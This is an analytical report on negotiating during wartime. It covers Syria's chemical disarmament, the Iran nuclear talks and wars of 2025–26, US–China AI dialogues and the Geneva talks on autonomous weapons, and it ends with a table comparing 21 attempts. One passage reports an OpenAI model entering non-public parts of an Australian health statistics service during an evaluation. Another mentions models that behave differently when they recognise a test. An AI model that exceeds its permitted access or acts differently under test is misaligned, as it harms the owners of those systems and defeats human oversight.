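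Assad's government was responsible for the inspectors' safety, and its troops controlled most of the roads they used. The OPCW and the United Nations ran the mission jointly, kept it to about 100 people, based some of them in Cyprus and used armoured vehicles. In May 2014 a separate OPCW team, sent to investigate chlorine attacks, was on its way to a rebel-held town when it hit a roadside bomb and came under fire, but everyone escaped.

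No country would take the whole stockpile, and Albania refused after street protests. Syrian troops drove the chemicals to the port of Latakia, and Danish and Norwegian cargo ships took them away, with Russian and Chinese warships among the escorts. An American ship, the *Cape Ray*, neutralised about 600 tonnes at sea, including the main ingredient of sarin. Plants in Britain, Finland, Germany and the United States destroyed most of the rest by January 2016. The fighting delayed the work but did not stop it. The most dangerous chemicals were due to leave by the end of 2013, but the first shipment did not sail until January 2014. The last left on 23 June, after fighting had cut off one site for weeks.

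### What Assad kept

Assad did not declare all of his chemical weapons programme. OPCW samples contained traces of nerve agents that Syria had not admitted making, and Syria amended its declaration many times. On 4 April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the rebel-held town of Khan Shaykhun. UN and OPCW investigators held the Syrian government responsible, partly because the sarin matched the government's production method. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base, and Russia later vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate.

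Syrian forces also dropped chlorine on rebel areas while the declared chemicals were leaving the country. Chlorine has many civilian uses, such as purifying water, so the treaty bans only its use as a weapon, and Syria could legally keep it.

Inspectors could investigate properly only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. Israel bombed suspected chemical sites in the days after his fall, and the OPCW's director warned that such strikes could destroy evidence. The new government let inspectors in, and they began visiting sites in March 2025. That spring the OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have been part of the programme, far more than Assad had acknowledged.

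The deal was still worth having because it removed most of a large arsenal shortly before Islamic State overran much of eastern Syria. It helped that Russia could get Assad to agree and that the main task was to remove a stockpile inspectors could weigh. But critics had reason to complain that the plan made Assad a partner, since it depended on his army holding the road to Latakia.

### The 2015 nuclear deal

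Iran's nuclear programme was harder to bargain over because much of it could be legal. Centrifuges enrich uranium by raising the share of the isotope U-235 above the 0.7% found in nature. Most power reactors need 3% to 5%, and a bomb needs about 90%. The same centrifuges can produce either, and most of the work comes early. Enriching natural uranium to 60% takes about 99% of the effort needed to reach 90%. An agreement therefore has to limit how far a country enriches uranium, how much enriched material it keeps and how many centrifuges it runs, and inspectors have to keep checking that the country stays within those limits.

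Iran accepted such limits in July 2015, in a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It agreed to cap uranium enrichment at 3.67% and its stockpile of enriched uranium at 300 kilograms for 15 years, remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges, and let IAEA inspectors into more places. These limits increased the time Iran would have needed to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. The other countries lifted sanctions in return.

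The parties reached this deal while Iran and the United States backed opposite sides in Syria and Yemen. Russia annexed Crimea during the talks, and its deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov hinted that Moscow might use them to retaliate against Western sanctions, but Russia kept cooperating. The parties compartmentalised further by leaving Iran's missiles and the militias it armed out of the deal. This made agreement possible, but it was also opponents' main complaint.

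Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, although Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the limits the next year and was enriching uranium to 60% by 2021. President Joe Biden was close to reviving the agreement in March 2022 when Russia, newly under sanctions for invading Ukraine, demanded guarantees for its trade with Iran. Russia stopped holding up the agreement within about ten days, but the United States and Iran never settled their remaining disputes.

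### Talks and strikes in 2025

In March 2025 Trump wrote to Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, offering talks with a 60-day deadline. Khamenei reportedly agreed after advisers warned him that war and economic crisis could bring down the government. Trump's envoy, Steve Witkoff, and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, began talks on 12 April, with Oman mediating, but the talks stalled over uranium enrichment.

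On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked the next day, two days before the sixth round of talks was due. American bombers joined the attack on 22 June, and the war ended two days later. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. In September it agreed to let inspections restart, but after the Security Council's old sanctions returned, it said it would suspend that agreement too (Davenport, 2025, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*).

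### War and negotiation in 2026

The two governments resumed talks in February 2026. A direct war followed, during which the two sides kept negotiating about the technology that one of them had given as a reason for attacking.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6–26 February | Three rounds of talks, with Oman mediating |
| 28 February | The United States and Israel attack and kill Khamenei; Iran strikes Israel, American bases and Gulf states, and chokes off shipping in the Strait of Hormuz |
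| 8 April | A ceasefire begins, brokered by Pakistan |
| 11–12 April | Vice-President JD Vance leads talks in Islamabad, which fail; the United States then blockades Iranian ports |
| 17 June | Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, sign the Islamabad memorandum |
| 21 June–1 July | Talks in Switzerland and Qatar, with Pakistan and Qatar mediating |
| July | Heavy fighting resumes |
| 17 August | The 60-day window for a final deal closes |
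| September | The IAEA's board reports Iran to the Security Council; Iran offers a plan to reopen the strait, with seven conditions |
| 11 October | A senior Iranian official calls the American reply inadequate |
| 12 November | Trump says the United States does not need a deal |
| 6 December | Araghchi says Iran will negotiate if Washington is sincere |

The Islamabad talks were the highest-level meeting between the United States and Iran since 1979, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Iran Ceasefire and Negotiations* (2026). Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on most points, but "the only point that mattered, NUCLEAR, was not" one of them.

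The June memorandum avoided that point. Iran repeated its promise never to build nuclear weapons, and the United States promised to end all sanctions. Davenport (2026) reports in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* that the two sides left enrichment to a final deal, due within 60 days. Until then, under the text in Iran Watch's *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding*, Iran was to keep its nuclear programme unchanged, and the United States was to impose no new sanctions and send no more forces to the region.

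The Doha Institute's *The Islamabad Memorandum* attributes the signing to a shared recognition that more fighting would bring neither side a decisive gain. The Carnegie Endowment concluded from almost 25 years of nuclear diplomacy with Iran that vague agreements fail and precise ones do better, even when they are permissive. It thought the memorandum ignored this lesson.

The interim deal had collapsed within a month, The Journal's *What remains of the Iran deal as fighting rages* (2026) reported in mid-July. The immediate dispute was over ships in the Strait of Hormuz. According to Davenport's *Trump Threatens Economic Warfare on Iran* (2026), both sides violated the ceasefire and paid little attention to nuclear matters in their exchanges through mediators that summer. CFR's *Trump's Iran Deal May Be Over* argues that Tehran now cares more about the Gulf than about its nuclear programme.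 If so, the war gave Iran a new means of pressure and made the original subject of the talks secondary.

Diplomacy had nearly stopped by November. Vance proposed direct talks in a letter, and Araghchi called the letter positive but saw no need to meet. On 12 November Trump told Vance to work on crime in American cities instead, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). In the latest report, Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026), Araghchi said that Washington could earn trust by meeting Iran's seven demands or by taking smaller steps first, and that Iran was also ready for another war.

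### What each side asked for

Iran never published its February offer. Davenport (2026), in *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran*, reconstructs it from the accounts of officials who knew its contents.

| Issue | United States, February | Iran, February | Positions around the June memorandum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | None; free reactor fuel instead | A pause of several years, then up to 20% for research reactors | Trump suggested a 15-year suspension; Iran wanted a shorter one |
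| Enriched uranium | Remove it from Iran | Dilute the 60% material and build up no new stock of gas | Both accepted dilution in Iran as a minimum; Trump still seemed to want the result shipped out |
| Inspection | Few details discussed | Broad IAEA oversight | Vance wanted early inspections; Iran put off access to bombed sites until a final deal |

Israel wanted more from Iran than Washington did. *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks* (Davenport, 2026) reports that in February Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, called for inspections without notice, an end to Iran's support for militias and a 300-kilometre limit on its missiles. After the memorandum, he said that it did not bind Israel, which made the agreement fragile because a third belligerent could restart the war.

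The dispute over uranium remains unresolved. In November, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council again ruled out sending enriched uranium abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*.

### What inspectors can still see

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% on 13 June 2025. A bomb takes roughly 25 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90%, so the stock would have been enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be running, but nobody outside Iran knows for certain where that uranium is now.

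Iran let inspectors back into some unbombed sites, including a research reactor in Tehran in December 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the quarter before the IAEA board's November 2026 meeting were at the Bushehr nuclear power plant. The United States, Britain, France and Germany told the meeting that nothing technical prevented inspectors from visiting the bombed sites.

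Satellite images have shown the IAEA regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan, where it believes Iran stores enriched uranium, but it cannot tell what the vehicles carry. The agency has never inspected Pickaxe Mountain, a deeply buried site near Natanz to which Iran may have moved thousands of centrifuges.

Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due there on 13 June, the day the bombing began. The International Atomic Energy Agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

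In September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The vote was 23 to 3, with China, Russia and Niger against, according to FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026). FDD expects China and Russia to oppose new penalties.

### Did force bring Iran to terms?

The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* quotes Trump as saying in November 2025 that the United States had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme and that Iran now wanted a deal. He still defends the 2026 war, and said the day after the November midterm elections that he would "do it again".

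Some evidence supports his view. Fear of war apparently helped persuade Khamenei to negotiate in 2025. That April, Iran reportedly opened by offering to return temporarily to 3.67% enrichment, and by February 2026, after the first war, it was offering to stop enriching for years. But the bombing had already stopped enrichment, and the US director of national intelligence testified in March 2026 that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capacity. So Iran was offering to pause something it was no longer doing, though a promise not to rebuild would still have been useful.

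The second war is harder to defend as a bargaining tool. Iran had offered to pause enrichment and dilute its enriched uranium before the war began, so Trump changed his terms at least as much as Iran did. In June, Hussain found in *2 wars later, US-Iran nuclear diplomacy returns to square one* that diplomacy was roughly back where it had been before the fighting.

In Syria the threat worked without an attack. Assad could see that handing over his weapons would prevent the strike, whereas Iran was bombed twice while it was making offers. Oman's foreign minister, Badr al-Busaidi, reported "substantial progress" after the talks of 26 February 2026, and the United States and Iran had agreed to hold technical talks on 2 March. He later wrote that they had twice been close to a real deal, according to Business Recorder's *Oman foreign minister slams US war on Iran, blames Israel* (2026). As the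 mediator, al-Busaidi had reason to describe the talks favorably, and American officials insisted that Iran was not serious.

The talks may have been cover for an attack, but this is less certain. Davenport believes Trump had probably chosen war before the last round ended. But she also blames Witkoff, who thought uranium was being enriched at a research reactor and dismissed Iran's offer partly because of his suspicions about that reactor. This suggests that incompetence was partly to blame, though to Iranian officials it would have looked much the same as bad faith.

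Either way, Iran now has little reason to think that concessions will keep it safe. Thomas Schelling argued that a threat works only if it comes with an assurance that the other side can avoid punishment by complying. Trump's assurances have been weak. In October 2026, for instance, he promised not to attack before the midterms, which were less than four weeks away. The June memorandum contained a much stronger promise, never to start a war or threaten force again. JINSA, a Washington group that favours close ties with Israel, objected in *Reversal of Fortunes* (2026) that this promise would apply even if Iran never accepted a satisfactory nuclear deal. Both sides therefore face Fearon's commitment problem. The United States wants to keep the threat in case Iran cheats, and Iran doubts that the threat will go away even if it complies.

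### Inspectors and target lists

Iranian officials say they cannot safely report on bombed sites while the threat of attack continues. Iran's envoy to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, told the agency's board in November that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring confuses cause and effect, according to the Iranian state outlet Press TV (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Iran has also asked IAEA members to consider banning attacks on nuclear facilities under inspection, according to NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group.

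The suspicion has a precedent. In the 1990s American intelligence used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services, and in December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed some of the services' buildings. The inspectors did not return for almost four years.

Inspections are a less convincing explanation for why Iran's plants were hit in 2025. Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan had been public knowledge for years, and Western governments had exposed Fordow in 2009 using their own intelligence, so Israel did not need the IAEA to find them. But Iran has more reason to fear inspections since the bombing, because a visit now would show an attacker which strikes had failed and where the surviving uranium was.

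Countries can disclose sites without making them targets. India and Pakistan have promised not to attack each other's nuclear facilities and have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992, including in January 2026, after they fought in May 2025. Each can hit the other's facilities if its own are attacked, but Iran has no comparable means of deterring the United States.

### Why Iran is the closest parallel to AI

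Negotiating a cap on frontier AI would resemble the Iran talks more than any of the older cases. Centrifuges, like AI chips, are dual-use. The talks also concern what a country may develop, as an AI cap would, whereas the bans on gas concerned what armies could use. Enrichment takes place in large, expensive plants that a rival can find and bomb, and some strategists already discuss that option for AI data centres. Syria's stockpile of chemical weapons could be shipped away, but a country that gives up enriched uranium can make more, so monitoring has to last as long as the limits do.

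The United States could bomb Iran without risking its own survival, but it could not do the same to China, which has nuclear weapons. The United States and China would therefore find it much harder to force a deal on each other, though each would also have less reason to fear that inspections were preparation for an attack.

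## AI talks held during the wars of the 2020s

The United States and China have held talks about AI on and off since 2024, and neither has threatened to attack the other over the technology. During that time the United States has armed Ukraine and fought Iran, and it accuses Chinese companies of helping both Russia and Iran. Countries directly involved in wars have also been discussing AI at United Nations talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input. Russia and Ukraine both take part, as do Israel and the United States.

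### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments would talk about AI. Officials met only once before Biden left office, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and issued no joint statement. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The meeting went ahead even though the White House announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars and semiconductors the same day.

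*AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, puts some of the blame on Beijing for sending diplomats instead of engineers and scientists. But the American team came from the White House and the State Department, and the two sides had not agreed on what to discuss.

The United States and China cooperated more easily in the UN General Assembly in 2024. China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI in March, and the United States backed a Chinese one in July on helping poorer countries build their AI capacity. Both resolutions passed without a vote and cover only civilian uses.

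At a summit in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the main result of that year, and both governments included it in their published accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had already made the same pledge, and in May 2024 an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to match it.

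The Lima statement required little of either country, since neither was known to be planning to let a machine launch its missiles. It contains no definitions or verification measures. It also leaves open how far AI may shape the warnings and advice a leader would act on, which is probably the greater danger.

### Resuming the talks in 2026

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and he and Xi Jinping agreed to resume discussing AI. Specialists disagreed about how much this mattered. DigiChina's *Forum*, published by a Stanford University project, described the promise of the new channels for dialogue as uncertain. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, wrote that the summit had moved AI into a more pragmatic framework. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts of the whole summit and found a "mutually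 useful ambiguity", in which each side claimed to have agreed on stability but meant something different by it.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York on 20 September, during trade talks (Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026)). China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

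Xi then made a state visit to Washington, where the two leaders agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but they did not publish a joint text. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, quotes the American wording from the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese version.

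| Subject | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| What it covers | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For AI-related incidents |

The White House said the United States and China had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but China kept calling it AI. This may just be branding, since the White House uses the new term for AI in general. It could still cause trouble if one government thinks the channel is for the most powerful models and the other expects to hear about any serious incident involving AI.

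The governments also differed in how much they said about the agenda. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected them to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary mentioned neither. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

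### What counts as an incident?

An incident channel is useful only if each government knows when to send a warning and how to respond to one. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found on 17 November that neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel, what counted as a reportable incident or what should follow an alert.

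An incident in June 2026 shows why the threshold is hard to set. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. If an American model did the same to a Chinese ministry, Beijing might reasonably take it for an American cyberattack. A quick warning could prevent that, but it would also reveal to a rival that an American company had lost control of a model, and what the model could do. Christopher LaRoche worries about this kind of misreading in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article that EconoTimes cites.

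The dialogue's November session was supposed to deal with such questions. 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported that negotiators had run short of time in September and had left the specifics for November. It suggested that the two countries should:

- agree on how to classify and grade AI risks, starting with what counts as a "major risk" or a serious loss of control;
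- decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if a government fails to report one;
- place their talks in a wider framework in which more countries have a say.

Imposing consequences for failing to report is the most ambitious of these ideas, because it would make reporting over the hotline mandatory. A commentator proposed it, and neither government has publicly adopted it. By 17 November, the governments had not announced a separate date for the session. Bessent had said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen two days later would advance the dialogue.

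Even a well-designed channel fails if one side doesn't answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In September 2026 the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The memorandum may matter as much as the AI channel, because an AI incident that looks like an attack would probably reach the military first.

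### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Trump told NBC afterwards that they had discussed superintelligence and thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails", but had not gone into what "minimum" meant (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation of the technology.

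Bessent was more specific on CNBC the next day, saying the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later said that a human should be involved before any major military operation is launched.

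These versions are quite different. If a human must be involved in every military decision, a drone could not choose its own target. If the rule applies only to launching a major operation, a general could order an attack and leave thousands of drones to pick their own targets. Bessent is a finance minister and was describing a conversation on television, so he may not have chosen his words carefully.

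China's official account does not confirm the understanding. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". That phrase is broad enough to include military decisions, but the account does not mention them. It does not contradict Bessent, but it does not commit China to what he described either. In 2024, by contrast, both governments published the pledge on nuclear weapons.

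*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 28 November 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Checking compliance would be very difficult because, from outside, a missile fired on an officer's order looks the same as one fired on a computer's. A rival would need records from inside the other side's command system, which no military is likely to hand over and which would be easy to falsify. Even accurate records might prove little, since an officer who approves hundreds of computer-selected targets a day takes part in each decision but does not really make it.

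For now, the understanding depends on each government's own wish to control its forces. That wish is very strong for nuclear weapons but weaker for drones and air defences, where waiting for a person to decide can mean losing.

### Did the wars, Taiwan or chips hold up the talks?

China has suspended talks on other subjects because of disputes over Taiwan before. In August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited the island, China cancelled or suspended eight kinds of cooperation, including military and climate talks. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks over US arms sales to Taiwan. Xi agreed to the Lima statement four months later, although the United States had not changed its policy on arms sales.

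In Shenzhen, Xi told Trump to do the right thing on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions to relations. Trump said the United States does not support "Taiwan independence". Xi did not publicly tie the AI talks to Taiwan, but his warning covered relations as a whole, including those talks. Before the September summit, the Heritage Foundation's *Xi Comes to Washington* urged Trump not to treat arms sales to Taiwan as bargaining leverage.

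The war with Iran put more strain on relations between the United States and China. Around the time of the May summit, the State Department sanctioned three Chinese companies for supplying satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). The Treasury also targeted Chinese refineries that bought Iranian oil, and Beijing ordered its companies not to comply. Trump went to Beijing despite these disputes and a White House memo that had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI.

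By September, Iran had become one of the easier subjects for the two leaders, although the war had harmed relations between their countries. Both governments said that Iran should honour its promise not to develop nuclear weapons and that no country should charge tolls on international waterways, a reference to the Strait of Hormuz. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that Trump returned to both points in Shenzhen.

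The war in Ukraine seems to have affected the US-China talks less. Russia is not part of the dialogue or the incident channel. Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen for their peace declaration but said it set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

Chip controls are closest to the subject of the talks, because the United States uses them to limit Chinese AI without China's consent. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies can rent in overseas data centres. The United States had also signed an agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. China News Service (2026) reports that a journalist asked Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman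 Mao Ning whether the agreement would affect the summit. She criticised exclusive "small circles" in AI, but said of the summit only that the two sides remained in contact about it.

Bessent also wanted to keep the subjects apart. He said that competition would not affect the military understanding, and that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. That lead may be shrinking. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the top Chinese models scored about 3% below American ones on benchmarks, compared with 15% earlier in the year.

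Both governments therefore kept AI separate from their other disputes in 2026, and neither publicly demanded a concession on a war, Taiwan or chips in return for talking. This was easy because the talks did not require either side to give up chips, models or weapons, so neither had much to withhold.

But the AI talks are also tied to trade because they began inside the trade consultations, with Bessent leading for the United States. The two countries' trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, and they left the decision on its future to a summit in Miami in mid-December. If the truce broke down, the same officials would be running both the AI dialogue and the trade war.

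### Autonomous weapons in Geneva

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons are a harder test because some of the participants are using these weapons against each other. Governments hold the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. The talks began in 2014 and have taken place in a formal group of experts since 2017.

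Because the group of experts decides by consensus, Russia was able to hold up its agenda in March 2022, two weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the delegates had to meet informally. The talks continued, and in November 2023 the convention's members, including Russia and Ukraine, told the group to draft elements of a possible agreement "without prejudging its nature", leaving open whether it would be binding.

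The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, has since revised a draft known as the rolling text. The May 2025 version describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target and engage it without human intervention in those tasks. States would not use any such weapon that could not be used in line with the laws of war. They would keep "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over other autonomous weapons, for example by limiting the types of target and where and how long the weapon operates. Each state would review its own weapons and train its own operators, and the text does not provide for inspectors.

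In September 2025, 42 countries said the draft was a good enough basis for negotiating a treaty. The General Assembly, where a majority is enough to pass a resolution, has also voted each year on one about autonomous weapons.

| General Assembly vote | For | Against | Abstaining | How some belligerents and their suppliers voted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Russia against; United States for; Israel abstained |
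| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Russia against; United States for; Israel and Ukraine abstained |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Russia, the United States and Israel against |

Some states voted against these resolutions even though they only asked for reports and further talks and created no obligations. The American vote changed after Trump replaced Biden, and the change of president probably explains the new vote better than any change on the battlefield.

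Russia argues that existing law is sufficient and opposes a new treaty on autonomous weapons. Israel also relies on existing law and has argued that such weapons could make attacks more precise. The United States has preferred voluntary standards. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each target.

Ukraine has a more immediate reason for caution. Russian jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, often just before the drone reaches its target. Software that tracks the target can guide the drone the rest of the way. Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia and depends heavily on drones, so a rule against such software would hurt it badly, especially if Russia cheated. Russia is adding similar software to its drones.

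It was easier to refrain from using gas in the Second World War because armies had little enthusiasm for it, whereas autonomous guidance is spreading during the fighting because soldiers find it works.

China, by contrast, supported a ban in 2018 on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them. But it defined them as weapons that nobody can switch off and that evolve on their own, so the ban would cover hardly anything an army would want. China abstained in 2025.

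The group's mandate runs to the convention's review conference, which the members scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026. The conference also works by consensus, so supporters of a binding treaty could start negotiating one there only if Russia, the United States and Israel did not object. All three voted against the much weaker resolution of 2025.

Supporters could instead negotiate outside the convention, as governments did for the treaties banning landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia, the United States and Israel joined neither. The war in Ukraine has also weakened the landmine treaty among its members. In 2025, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were leaving, although none of them was at war. A withdrawal by a country at war takes effect only when the war ends, so Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty, although the text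 has no provision for suspension. A ban on autonomous weapons without the main military powers would face the same pressure whenever a member felt threatened.

### A foundation, or a mistake?

Optimists see the US-China steps as something to build on. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press in September that the emphasis on regular contact between officials could make stability "more durable and institutionalized". The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), published before that summit, is more guarded, though the rest of its headline says not to count the two leaders out.

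At a Brookings Institution event in October, reported in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Kyle Chan of Brookings recommended "selective sharing", in which the governments would start by discussing incidents that were already public and share more over time. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges on containing models and on testing models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Both proposals would let the two countries improve safety without promising each other restraint.

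R Street agrees that talking is useful but warns against signing anything. It cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the United States and Britain planned their fleets around limits that Japan later abandoned, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union secretly violated while remaining a member. R Street expects AI limits to fail in the same ways because nothing in AI can be counted as a navy's tonnage can.

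Neither example supports a general rule against signing. For much of the time the naval treaty was in force, the United States built fewer warships than it was allowed, so the treaty was not the main limit on its navy. The United States had given up biological weapons before it signed the convention, which had no inspections. The examples better support the lesson that governments should not sign limits they cannot check. That counts against putting the Shenzhen understanding into a treaty as it stands, but an incident channel carries little of this risk, because a country that receives no warnings is no worse off than before.

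James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, reached a similar view for more practical reasons. Asked at Brookings whether arms control was the right framework for AI at this stage, he said, "The short answer is no." He pointed out that the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data needed for such negotiations. Regular dialogue is one of the few ways to change either condition.

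More pessimistic observers doubt that even talks will get far. Chan himself warned that distrust could hinder them. American officials accuse China of stealing models, and China sees chip controls as an attempt to hold it back. But distrust did not prevent the Lima statement, and in 2026 the dialogue continued through sanctions, a war with Iran and new chip controls.

A crisis over Taiwan would be a much more serious test of the new channel. An unexplained AI incident would be most dangerous then, and in 2022 Beijing responded to a visit to Taiwan by cutting off contacts meant to prevent accidents. The channel would be more likely to survive such a crisis if the two governments agreed in advance to keep it open whatever else they suspended, but they have not publicly promised to do so.

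## Conditions that made wartime agreements possible

Rivals have made promises at least as demanding as keeping an AI channel open through a crisis. Some kept them for decades, while others broke them within days. The table compares 21 attempts.

| Attempt | How directly the parties were fighting | What they gave up or would have given up | How they checked | Who else had to help or agree | What happened when fighting worsened |
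|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner deals, 1917–18 | Direct war | Custody of some captives | Counted arrivals | The Netherlands and Switzerland | Transfers continued |
| Appeal against gas, 1918 | Direct war | A weapon already in use | Soldiers would have noticed | The ICRC | No agreement |
| Restraint on gas, 1939–45 | Direct war | Using gas, but not making it | Soldiers would have noticed | Almost nobody | Held in Europe |
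| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Direct wars in 1982 and since 2022 | Bases they did not need | Unlimited inspection | The other members | Survived, but some new rules stalled |
| Test ban, 1963 | Near-war the year before | All but underground tests | Own instruments | Nobody | Survived later proxy wars |
| Smallpox eradication, 1958–80 | Proxy wars | Money and vaccine | Health workers searched for cases | WHO and infected countries | Continued |
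| SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1972 | Proxy war | More launchers, nationwide missile defence | Satellites | Nobody | Summit went ahead |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Proxy war | Germ weapons, on paper | No system | Other members | Soviet Union cheated throughout |
| SALT II, 1979 | Proxy war soon after signing | Growth beyond set limits | Satellites | Nobody abroad | Never in force, but mostly observed until 1986 |
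| INF Treaty, 1987 | Proxy war, nearing its end | A whole class of missiles | Inspectors | European host countries | Talks continued |
| New START, 2010 | Proxy war from 2022 | Little | Inspectors, data and satellites | Nobody | Checks ended before limits |
| Syria's chemical weapons, 2013 | Proxy war | Syria: most of its stockpile; United States: a strike | Inspectors | Countries with ships and plants | Removal ran late; Syria hid part |
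| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Proxy wars | Iran: most enrichment; others: sanctions | Inspectors | Five other powers | Survived until the United States left |
| Black Sea grain deal, 2022 | Direct war | Russia: part of its blockade | Joint ship searches | Turkey and the UN | Russia slowed it, then left |
| Russia–Ukraine prisoner swaps | Direct war | Captives | Counted arrivals | Mediators such as the UAE | Continued |
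| Energy truces, 2025–26 | Direct war | Strikes on power and fuel | No agreed monitors | The United States | Soon failed |
| Vaccination pauses | Direct or civil war | Hours or days of fighting | Health workers on the spot | UN agencies, an archbishop | Second Gaza round shrank |
| Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | Some members at war | Samples and shares of vaccine | Still under negotiation | Most WHO members | Talks continued, annex unfinished |
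| US–Iran memorandum, 2026 | Direct war | Iran: nuclear growth; United States: new sanctions | Inspectors, mostly shut out | Pakistan and Qatar | Collapsed within a month |
| US–China AI talks, 2024–26 | No fighting | Almost nothing | No system | Nobody | Continued |
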